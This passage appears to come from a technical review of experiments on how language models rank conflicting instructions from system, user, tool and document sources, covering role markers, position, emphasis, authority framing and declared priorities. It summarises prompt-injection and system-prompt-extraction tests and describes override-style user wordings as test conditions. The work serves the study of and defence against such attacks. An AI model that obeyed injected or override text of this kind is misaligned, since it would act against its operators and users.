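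### Whether role training teaches position instead

If a model learns the hierarchy from examples in which the system message always comes first, it may learn to obey whatever comes first. The Llama model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned roughly did this. Bland sentences disrupted that model far more when they came before the key instruction than when they came after it.

Wang and colleagues suspect that role markers are a weak signal. Models see few role markers in pretraining, but are already very good at recognising the start of a text. When they also trained the model's internal representation of the marker tokens to strengthen the signal, Llama's resistance to four sets of attacks changed by at most 3 points.

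Their more successful remedy changes the tokens' position numbers. If the last system token is number 8, the first user token would normally be number 9. Wang and colleagues skip ahead, for example by 512, which leaves a wide gap between the two messages but keeps the order within each. After fine-tuning with this gap, Llama withstood 62% of one set of attempts to extract the system message, up from 33% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its resistance rose only from 33% to 37% on a set of attempts to take over its task, and fell from 90% to 85% on another set. On the first two sets, Gemma 2 9B improved from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. Performance on ordinary requests barely changed.

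These experiments can't establish that the models learned to recognise roles independently of order. The system message came before the user message in every training and test prompt, even when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the two, so role and order are aliased. The gap makes the boundary between earlier and later text easier to detect, but it doesn't separate the two cues. Wang and colleagues accept relative order as a legitimate signal, which is reasonable for an application that never changes its layout. A developer who repeats a policy in a system message at the end would need results from the missing cells, where a system message follows the user message. The tests also treat everything in the user message as data to process, so they don't cover a user who gives legitimate instructions.

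The operator test includes late system messages. Both gpt-oss models followed a late developer message 12 to 20 points more often than an early one, whereas a model that had learned only to obey the earliest text would follow the late one less often. When the same labelled text was in a user message, the models didn't follow it more often when it came last. The role marker therefore has a substantial effect on these models, whatever other cues they use.

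But the marker doesn't necessarily determine the outcome when other cues conflict with it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect roles from a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers, so the examples differed only in the marker. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening.

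The classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text. Ye and colleagues report that a passage's position can similarly override its marker. The operator and gardening results are compatible because the operator test changes the marker while keeping the wording and order the same, whereas the gardening test sets the marker against the style of the text.

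## Measured effects of wording strength and framing

The operator and boundary tests kept the wording of every instruction fixed, so they can't measure the effect of a firmer tone or a more impressive source. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a wording grid that varies the tone on both sides. Each side has the bare instruction and four other versions, and the table describes those other eight.

| Side | Wording | What it adds to the instruction |
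|---|---|---|
| System | Compliance | Says the model must comply whatever the user asks |
| System | Authority | Says the configuration is locked and outranks the user |
| System | Persona | Says the rule is core to the assistant's identity |
| System | Safety | Cites policy and warns that violations will be flagged |
| User | Authority | Claims that the system instructions have changed |
| User | Helpfulness | Says that following the rule is the most helpful response |
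| User | Pleading | Says that the rule matters a great deal to the user |
| User | Override | Tells the model to set aside what came before |

The authority wording raised compliance with the system message by 27 points on gpt-oss-20b when the user's instruction was plain, but it made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 8B.

The authority wording had a weaker effect on Llama in log-odds as well as in shares, so Llama's low starting point doesn't explain its smaller gain. A gain of 27 points at least triples the odds, wherever it starts. Llama followed the system message in 10% of conflicts over the whole grid, and tripling the odds from there would give about 25%.

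The override wording shows the opposite pattern. It kept the two Llama models at or below the 2% mentioned earlier with every system wording, but caused no comparable drop in gpt-oss-20b or the two larger Gemma 4 models. Gemma 4 31B stayed high in all 25 cells. Balp-Straffon and colleagues show the remaining models' grids as heat maps and don't estimate the interaction between system and user wording.

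The drop on Llama 3.1 8B is small in absolute terms. If the override column is at or below 2% and the overall average is 10%, the other four columns must average about 12%. The override wording therefore lowered the system message's rate by about 10 percentage points, although it cut the odds by a factor of six or more.

The 27-point gain on gpt-oss-20b is larger than the 11 points that the developer role added in format tasks in the operator test, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different conflicts. The grid also can't show how much of the 27-point gain comes from firmness alone.

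### Emphasis by itself

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested emphasis more simply. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting rules, such as answering in English or in French. The system message held one rule, and the user message held the task and the opposing rule. Each pair was also tested with the rules swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts. The emphasised version added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. Geng and colleagues ran both the plain and emphasised versions with short instructions and with long, detailed ones. The table shows how often the reply satisfied only the system message's rule.

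| Model | Short, plain | Short, emphasised | Long, plain | Long, emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |

Emphasis helped in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The average gain was about 10 points with short instructions and 5 with long ones. The largest gain was on Llama 3.1 70B, which still followed the system's rule less than a third of the time.

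These percentages count all replies, including those that satisfied neither rule. Some of the gain could come from replies that would otherwise have failed both rules, rather than from replies that would have followed the user. The comparison also lacked a version with a neutral sentence of the same length, which would have shown whether any introduction to the rule has a similar effect.

There is little evidence on the effect of emphasis alone. Geng and colleagues tested one emphatic sentence, on one side of the conflict, with models from 2024. Neither their experiment nor the wording grid tests capital letters as emphasis or compares "must" with "should" in otherwise identical sentences. Neither gives both sides the same emphatic sentence, so we don't know whether the effects would cancel out.

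### Social framing against chat roles

Geng and colleagues also report that social framings influence models more than system and user roles do. The framings concern workplace authority (a chief executive against an intern), expertise, and consensus (a majority against a minority). If this is right, an attacker who can only write text has a stronger means of influencing the model than the developer who controls the roles.

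The two tests being compared use different message layouts. In the role test, the system's rule is in its own message at the start, and the opposing rule comes later, beside the task. In the social test, both rules are in one user message. The table shows results for three of the models, with short instructions, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Each figure is the share of replies that followed the rule with the higher-ranked role or the stronger social framing.

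| Model | System role | Workplace authority | Expertise | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 42.5% | 54.8% | 52.4% |

A model that completely ignored the social framings could produce similar numbers, so their apparently much stronger effect may not be real. Each rule takes the favoured framing in turn, so such a model would follow the favoured rule and the other rule equally often. If 15% of its replies satisfied neither rule, it would follow each in 42.5% of replies. That is almost exactly Llama 3.1 8B's figure for workplace authority, and this model failed to follow a rule about 20% of the time even when no other rule conflicted with it.

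Some figures for long instructions are better evidence. Llama 3.1 70B followed the rule with workplace authority in 60.8% of replies and the other rule in at most 39.2%. This gap of at least 21.6 points can be attributed to authority, provided that neither rule had an advantage from its position in the message. Qwen2.5-7B's figures for long instructions were between 31% and 37%, which is compatible with no effect or a small effect in the opposite direction.

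Most of the contrast in the table arises because the system's rule is rarely followed, and the layout may partly explain this. In Laddha and colleagues' boundary test, splitting the message alone lowered the first instruction's win rate by 20 to 61 points. A model could therefore follow the early system message rarely and the chief executive's rule nearly half the time even if it ignored both roles and social framings.

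A fair test would use the same two-message layout throughout. The experimenter would swap the "chief executive" and "intern" labels in one comparison and change only the first message's role in the other, then compare the two effects.

The same problem may affect *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), which found that system-user conflicts and social conflicts occupy distinct subspaces of a model's activations, and that the model resolves only the social conflicts consistently. If the two sets of prompts differ in layout as they do in *Control Illusion*, the subspaces could be distinct because one set uses one message and the other uses two.

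### Titles and stated precedence

A label such as "chief executive" leaves the model to infer whose instruction should take priority. An explicit statement of whose instruction takes priority may have a very different effect.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examines how far a model defers to a partner's judgment, not how it chooses between instructions. In a pilot, describing the partner's credentials and expertise produced a 6% asymmetry in deference, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The full experiment assigned junior and senior roles and specified whose judgment took precedence. The asymmetry between two copies of the same model was 35% (p < 0.001). Other changes between the pilot and the full experiment could account for part of the difference.

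In an earlier version of *Control Illusion*, released in 2025, Geng and colleagues gave models two conflicting rules and told them which to follow if the two conflicted. This helped, but inconsistently. It worked much better when the prompt also labeled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", perhaps because the model could then tell which rule the statement referred to. The statement was about as effective in the user message as in the system message.

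An experimenter should therefore treat a title and a statement of precedence as separate factors. The authority wording in the five-by-five grid includes a statement of precedence, so its 27-point effect on gpt-oss-20b is little evidence of what effect a title would have.

### Framing against position in Gemma 4

Fitch measured the effects of framing and position in the same prompts, using Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Each prompt contains two short documents that recommend different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", followed by a question about which to use. In the main condition, one document is an official guideline and the other is a team update.

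Fitch began with 15 pairs of project-management words. One pair failed because its words differed in their number of tokens, and another failed the residual check on the counterbalancing, which left 13 for the analysis. Each pair appeared in the four counterbalanced arrangements described earlier. The ten conditions varied the headers and the sentences below them. Four of these used differently worded sentences for the two documents and ran twice, with the sentences swapped the second time, which brought the total to 14 versions. The 14 pairs that passed the token check therefore required 14 × 4 × 14 = 784 forward passes, or single runs of the model on a prompt.

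A forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token, so Fitch didn't need to sample replies. The outcome is the difference between the two words' log-probabilities, in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds of one word against the other by about 2.72.

In the main condition, framing had an effect of 1.054 nats (95% interval 0.907 to 1.258) and position had an effect of 0.265 nats (0.137 to 0.421) in favour of the first document. These are half-effects, so swapping the sources changes the log-odds by 2.108 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 8. Swapping the positions multiplies them by about 1.7. For an average pair, the favoured source would have about a 79% chance of winning when placed first and 69% when placed last.

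Gemma favoured the team update over the official guideline. The update described its recommended word as "the newly updated specification", effective now, while the opposing sentence said that official guidelines required the other word. A careful human reader might also conclude that the update had replaced the guideline. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Gemma favours text described as current than that it follows official sources. Both documents had a framing, so the experiment can't show how either would do against a neutral one.

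Fitch reports that framing outweighed position by roughly 4 to 1, but warns against treating the ratio as a fixed property of the model. In another version of the same condition, the sentences ended with the answer, after a set phrase such as "is Agile". There, the framing effect was only about 0.515 nats and the position effect 0.205, a ratio of 2.5. The average margin of framing over position across pairs, ignoring the direction of each pair's position effect, was 0.774 nats in the main condition and 0.316 in this version.

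### How wording changes the effect of position

The first document had an advantage in all ten conditions, but its size varied about fivefold. The table gives the half-effects in nats.

| Headers | Sentences | With the set phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical apart from the answer | 0.485 | 0.884 |
| Neutral | Differently worded | 0.377 | 0.635 |
| Framed | Identical apart from the answer | 0.679 | 0.569 |
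| Framed | Differently worded | 0.172 | 0.482 |
| Framed | Sentences also state the source | 0.205 | 0.265 |

When two words are equally attractive, an advantage of 0.884 nats gives the first document a 71% chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.172 nats gives it 54%. A developer therefore can't apply the advantage of first place measured in one template to another.

With neutral headers and identical sentences, removing a repeated phrase raised the first document's advantage from 0.485 to 0.884. Fitch had suspected that the model was copying this phrase from the first document, but in that case removing it should have lowered the advantage.

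The table also shows how a confounded comparison can reverse an interaction. Fitch asked whether framed headers weaken the first document's advantage by the same amount when the sentences are identical as when they differ. Without the set phrase, the headers reduced the advantage by 0.315 nats for identical sentences (0.884 to 0.569) and by 0.153 for different ones (0.635 to 0.482). The interaction is 0.153 − 0.315 = −0.162, with an interval from −0.303 to −0.034.

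An older version of the test used identical sentences that contained the phrase and differently worded ones that didn't. With the phrase, framed headers raised the advantage by 0.194 instead of reducing it. The interaction was then 0.153 − (−0.194) = +0.347. The sign changed because the phrase varied along with the wording. Fitch replaced this test with the clean one.

But the clean estimate applies only to prompts without the phrase. When both kinds of sentence contain it, the same calculation gives 0.205 + 0.194 = +0.399, though this comparison isn't clean either, because the phrase appears twice in one kind of prompt and once in the other. Still, the effect of framed headers on identical sentences differed by 0.509 nats depending on whether the phrase was present (interval 0.316 to 0.687). So Fitch's conclusion that authority headers always reduce the first document's advantage doesn't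 extend to prompts with the phrase.

Counterbalancing matters more here than any of these interactions. Fitch's pilot runs, which were not counterbalanced, produced a 1.58-nat artefact, six times the half-effect of position in the main condition. If that figure is a full swing, the artefact is about three times the full effect of position.

The study covers only one model, 13 pairs of English nouns from one field, and prompts with two short documents. The header and the sentence also changed together in the main condition, so the 1.054 nats measure their combined effect. Fitch writes that separating their effects would require another condition, with an authority header above a neutral sentence.

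Four of the ten conditions seem to have this combination already. Fitch uses the framing term there as a check, expecting it to be near zero, and reports that no residual exceeded 15.1% of the main framing effect (about 0.16 nats). If the headers in those conditions worked as Fitch describes, the sentences produced most of the effect and the headers very little.

### Trusted and untrusted evidence

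Source labels can also change how a model uses evidence. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 450 tasks in which an agent must choose a tool and fill in its arguments. They added one statement to the prompt, with a line above it marking its source as trusted or untrusted. The statement either supported the correct choice or suggested a competing one. This design crosses source authority with the choice the statement favors, but the tasks involve conflicting evidence rather than conflicting instructions.

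The table shows how much the added statement changed the model's score for the correct choice, in log-odds summed over its tokens.

| Added statement | Trusted source | Untrusted source | Difference due to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct choice | +0.448 | −0.052 | 0.500 |
| Suggests a competing choice | −2.079 | −1.098 | 0.981 |

The interaction is 0.981 − 0.500 = 0.481, with an interval from 0.413 to 0.550. Calling the source untrusted roughly halved the harm from a competing statement but didn't remove it.

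The supporting and competing statements differ in text, so something other than their relation to the correct choice could produce the interaction. Liao and colleagues therefore treat the interaction as secondary. In a better-controlled check, they changed only the source marker on a competing statement already in the prompt. A trusted marker made the statement more damaging in all four models tested, by an average of 1.15 (range 0.58 to 1.94).

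Effects on the agents' actions were much smaller. Switching the source marker changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points across five models. Some gap would be likely even if the marker mattered equally in both cases, because the models were usually right and a supporting statement had few errors to correct.

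Marking the competing source as untrusted corrected more choices (4.0%) than it made wrong (1.2%). Adding an explicit policy on which sources to trust cut errors from untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. But the policy also cut errors from trusted competing statements, and with it in place the marker still changed about 5% of choices. The policy seems to have made the models more accurate without making them more responsive to the source.

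### Graded source wordings

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested factual claims by asking trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. They varied how authoritative the note sounded across four wordings. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest correct answers and a "verified source" changed the most, but the two wordings in between didn't always fall in order. Every note named the same wrong answer, so the presence of a note alone can't explain the differences. However, the scale runs from hedged suggestions to verified attributions, so it varies phrasing strength and framing together.

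The strongest wording changed between 45% and 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models, but only 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumar and Chopra also compared this note with a user's claim to be a domain expert. The table shows the percentage-point rise in wrong answers for five of the models.

| Model | Verified source | Expert user |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
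| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

In this comparison too, wording strength varies with framing. The expert user was only "pretty sure" of the answer, while the verified source stated it without hedging, so a more confident user might have had more influence.

Another of their tests avoids this by naming either a verified expert source or the user as the speaker, then quoting the same claim. The verified source still had more influence, by 20 points on Qwen3.5, 34 on OLMo 3.1 and 50 on gpt-oss-20b.

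These results concern which claims a model accepts as true. A model could rank instructions perfectly and still have this weakness. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent might ignore a document's request to override its instructions but still accept the document's false account of the task.

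## Whether pairwise results hold in larger and more realistic conflicts

Most experiments so far test two conflicting instructions in a prompt of a few lines. A coding agent may face conflicting instructions from its operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and its own saved notes, all inside much longer text. Five sources form only ten pairs, so an auditor could test every pair and try to predict from the results how a model would resolve larger conflicts, but this requires an assumption about how the pairwise preferences combine.

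### Luce's choice axiom

The usual assumption is Luce's choice axiom, which R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are present. Each option i then has a fixed strength vᵢ, and its chance of winning in a set of options S is:

P(i wins in S) = vᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all options in S)

Suppose a model follows the user over the operator with odds of 2 to 1, and the operator over a tool result with odds of 3 to 1. If the tool result has a strength of 1, then the operator has a strength of 3 and the user has a strength of 6. The model should follow the user over the tool result in 6/7 of their conflicts, or 86%, which the auditor can check with more pairwise tests. In a three-way conflict, the model should follow the user 60% of the time, the operator 30% and the tool result 10%.

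The axiom can fail when two options resemble each other. Suppose the operator's instruction has strength 3 and conflicts with two tool results that ask for different things, each with strength 1. Under the axiom, the operator's instruction should win 60% of the time, down from 75% against one tool result. But a model might first decide whether to act on tool results at all. The operator's instruction would then still win 75% of the time, and the two tool results would share the other 25%.

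*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version of this problem. If half the public prefers red buses to blue ones, the axiom implies that splitting the red buses between two equally popular companies raises the red buses' combined share to two-thirds.

Language models appear to violate the axiom in other tasks. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a hosted model that classifies text by giving each option a probability. Adding one option typically shifted the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.52 nats. With a small Qwen model that read all the options in its prompt, the shift was 0.70 to 1.10 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of two to three. In economic choices, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language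 Models* (2026) found that models followed this axiom less closely than the other five it tested.

### The same pairs with different winners

Without the axiom, knowing the exact result for every pair may not be enough to predict the result of a three-way conflict. Laddha and colleagues give an example with three instructions, A, B and C, and two imaginary models. Each model has a preference order that varies from reply to reply, and it follows whichever instruction in the prompt ranks highest.

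| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference orders | A-B-C (50%), B-A-C (20%), C-B-A (30%) | A-B-C (20%), B-A-C (50%), C-A-B (30%) |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| Three-way winner | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |

The two models give the same results for every pair, but A usually wins the three-way conflict in one model and B usually wins it in the other. Luce's axiom gives A and B a strength of 7 each and C a strength of 3, so it predicts that C will win 18% of the time. C actually wins 30% of the time in both models, because the replies in which it beats A are the same ones in which it beats B.

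Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a more general result for the correlated probit model, in which each option's appeal varies randomly and the appeal of similar options can vary together. Infinitely many versions of this model produce the same pairwise results, but choices among three options are enough to tell them apart, however many options there are in total. An auditor who expects larger conflicts should therefore test some three-way ones.

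### Forecasting larger conflicts from pairs

Laddha and colleagues fitted logit models to two-way conflicts in each of their 26 settings, then used the models to predict which instruction would win in three- and five-way conflicts. The simplest model uses only each instruction's place in the order. A second also uses whether the instruction comes before or after the task. A third uses the order and a strength for each source, such as the user or a tool result.

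They compared the forecasts by log score, the average logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. For a single reply, a forecast scores −0.69 if it gave the actual outcome a 50% chance and −1.39 if it gave it a 25% chance. Replies with no winner count as a separate outcome.

| Setting | Equal chances | Order | Order and task | Order and source | Reference |
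|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | −1.606 | −1.176 | −1.078 | −1.193 | −0.910 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking on | −1.595 | −1.537 | −1.519 | −1.398 | −1.182 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.403 | −1.401 | −1.388 | −1.372 | −1.146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.562 | −1.475 | −1.459 | −1.421 | −1.237 |

The reference uses the outcomes actually observed for each set of sources in each order. The share of the gap recovered shows how far a forecast gets from equal chances (0%) to the reference (100%):

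share = (forecast − equal chances) / (reference − equal chances)

For Qwen3-14B, the forecast from order and task recovers 0.528 out of 0.696, or 76%. The same kind of forecast recovers 60% to 76% across the Qwen 3 settings, 19% to 62% on Qwen 3.5, and only 6% and 32% on the two gpt-oss models.

Including the task's position improved the forecast in all 26 settings, by 0.012 to 0.113 nats per reply. That raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 1% to 12% on average. Adding source strengths to a forecast that already used order helped in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 settings and on both gpt-oss models, but it helped in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 settings and made the forecast clearly worse in another three. Extra terms can't worsen the fit to the pairs, so whatever the strengths captured in the pairs did not carry over to larger conflicts.

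A forecast can be poor even if the model satisfies Luce's axiom, because the forecast also depends on how the logit models score order. They score it from 0 for the first instruction to 1 for the last, so neighbouring instructions are a full unit apart in a pair but only a quarter of a unit apart in a five-way conflict. If order doesn't work that way, the forecast will be wrong. The reference's accuracy is also overstated, because the reference comes from the same replies that it is scored on and so fits some of their random variation. Even so, its most likely winner was correct in only 44% to 70% of replies. Beyond the sources and their order, much of the outcome depends on the scenario, the task's position and chance.

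Laddha and colleagues also split three to five sources into two groups, with every source in a group asking for the same thing. They forecast how often the larger group would win by adding up the forecast chances of its sources. That group won 66% to 75% of decided replies, within 7 percentage points of the forecast in every setting. This is weak evidence for the fitted strengths, since a model that picked a source at random would side with the larger group about 69% of the time. The result does suggest that an instruction gains from repetition by several sources, roughly in proportion to their number.

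### Instructions inside realistic text

Most of these experiments use short prompts, which make the wording easy to control but may exaggerate the operator's influence. Laddha and colleagues sent the same instructions both on their own and inside realistic documents for 50 tool and file-writing scenarios. The table shows how often the operator's instruction won when it came first in a real system or developer message.

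| Setting | Bare | In realistic text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.7% | 45.8% | −29.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 70.1% | −15.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking off | 47.4% | 15.4% | −32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking on | 30.2% | 33.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 9.7% | 26.9% | +17.0 |

The operator's advantage shrank considerably on both gpt-oss models. On Qwen 3.5, the operator's share clearly fell in five settings and clearly rose in three. On Qwen 3, the share started between 2% and 20% and rose in five of ten settings.

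For Qwen3.5-122B, the bare prompts are also misleading about the effect of thinking. With thinking on, the operator did worse in bare prompts but better in realistic ones. The intervals for the two changes are far apart, so this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

The documents added length, moved the operator's instruction from the start of its message to the middle, and surrounded the competing instruction with text, all at the same time. An experimenter could separate these changes by embedding only one side at a time and by moving the instruction within a document of fixed length. The realistic prompts always put the operator's instruction in its real role, so they can't show whether the same text would do better in a user message, as it did in the bare tool and file-writing prompts.

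### More instructions in one prompt

Long prompts usually contain more instructions too, most of which don't conflict. To separate the number of instructions from the number of conflicts, Laddha and colleagues put 2, 4, 8 or 12 instructions in one operator message. For each of these totals, they used harmless filler instructions to keep the message the same length however many conflicts it contained. They measured how often the model carried out one of the conflicting options at all, so the test doesn't show which instruction wins.

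Increasing the number of conflicts among eight instructions from one to three changed that rate by −4.0 points on Qwen 3, −1.0 on Qwen 3.5 and −8.8 on gpt-oss, and all three intervals included zero. Increasing the number of instructions from two to twelve, with one conflict, lowered the rate by 17.6 points on Qwen 3.5 but had no clear effect on the other families. The Qwen 3.5 drop may be specific to one arrangement of the prompt, because the rate was 11.8 points higher when the twelve instructions contained six conflicts instead of one.

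The experiment used only ten sets of instructions, and the interval for gpt-oss in the first comparison runs from −18 to +1. Extra conflicts could still lower performance substantially.

### Declared priorities

An operator can also state which instruction should win. Laddha and colleagues put a rule in the system message that lower priority numbers take precedence, then tagged two conflicting user messages with different numbers from 1 to 6. The models followed the rule in 51% to 98.5% of decided replies. Thinking made the models follow this rule more often at nine of the twelve Qwen sizes, but did not make them follow the operator more often in general. The table shows the effect of thinking in percentage points.

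| Model | Following the declared priority | Following an operator instruction sent first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +11.1 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +7.0 | +12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +4.5 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +25.8 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +19.9 | −4.6 |

A model can therefore get better at applying a stated rule while giving less weight to the system message when no rule is stated. The two modes also used different sampling settings, which may explain part of each change.

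These rates are lower when undecided replies count as failures. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking followed the rule in 98.5% of decided replies but 87.1% of usable ones, and gpt-oss-20b's rate fell from 91.5% to 47.9%. No model reliably followed the rule in 95% of usable replies for any pair of priorities.

The gap between priority numbers is also confounded with which number wins. Qwen3.5-9B without thinking followed the rule 67% of the time when the numbers were one apart and 85% when they were five apart. A wider gap could make the rule clearer, but the winning number is also always 1 at the widest gap, because only 1 and 6 are five apart. When Laddha and colleagues held the winning number fixed, much of the apparent effect of the gap disappeared across the settings.

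*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested declared priorities on closed models, with up to 12 levels in one prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks, GPT-5.4 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 33.2% and Grok 4.20 31.7%. A task counts as passed only if the model follows every winning instruction, so a model can follow each one fairly reliably and still score low. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 reached 60.9% with high reasoning effort. Those tasks have an average of six winning style rules, and a model that followed each rule independently 92% of the time would score about the same.

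Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points when prompts had 12 priority levels instead of 6. They held the number of winning instructions fixed, but the total number of instructions and the number of conflicts rose with the number of levels. The 6-level prompts contained no conflicts, so the drop could come from having to resolve conflicts at all, regardless of the number of levels.

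Replacing priority ranks, where the lowest number takes precedence, with scores, where the highest does, lowered coding accuracy by about 8 points on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but raised it by 6 on Qwen3.5-122B. Estimates of how well a model follows declared priorities therefore depend partly on the notation.

### Carrying an estimate over to other prompts

Interactions can change an effect from one set of prompts to another. A design for role and position should therefore at least vary the task's place, the message boundaries, the type of task and the amount of surrounding text, or fix them at the values the application uses. If the application often combines three or more sources, some prompts should too.

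Some estimates can't be carried over, such as the gain from a late system message in Qwen 3, because Qwen 3.5 doesn't accept late system messages. The results for realistic text cover only tool calls and file writing, and provide little evidence about output format, where the effect of role was already different in bare prompts. The source strengths and the effect of thinking on the operator's share also differ by model family, so an auditor should re-estimate them for each new family.

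A small check can show whether pairwise results extend to larger conflicts. Suppose they predict that the model will follow the operator in 30% of three-way conflicts. With 100 new scenarios and one reply to each, the observed share has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the check has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point error in the prediction. The auditor can run the same check on prompts from the application's logs, after adding a conflicting instruction to each.

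### What is missing for closed models

The evidence on closed models comes mostly from fixed layouts. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 configurations, 19 of them closed. The closed configurations averaged 88.7% when a user contradicted the system message and 79.3% when a tool result contradicted the user, while the open-weight ones averaged 78.6% and 55.5%. A model's score on one kind of conflict did not reliably predict its score on the other. Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 92.7% on the first and 61.2% on the second, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%.

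McCauley and colleagues also varied the system message's wording by adding clauses, including an order to ignore attempts to override the rule. These additions raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a shared set of requests. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve and went from 98.4% to 100%. The clauses combine firmer wording with a statement of precedence, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

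Neither benchmark crosses role with position. Zhang and colleagues shuffle priorities relative to position but keep every conflict inside one message, where role can't vary. These studies report no closed-model results for the four layouts of the operator test, for the same two instructions placed in one message and in two, or for three-way conflicts predicted from pairwise results. The closed models they did test date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

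The operator test needs only four prompts per scenario, so cost is a minor obstacle. Hidden changes to the prompt are a larger one. If a provider's software moved late system messages to the start, two of the four layouts would become the same prompt, and the experimenter might conclude that position has no effect.
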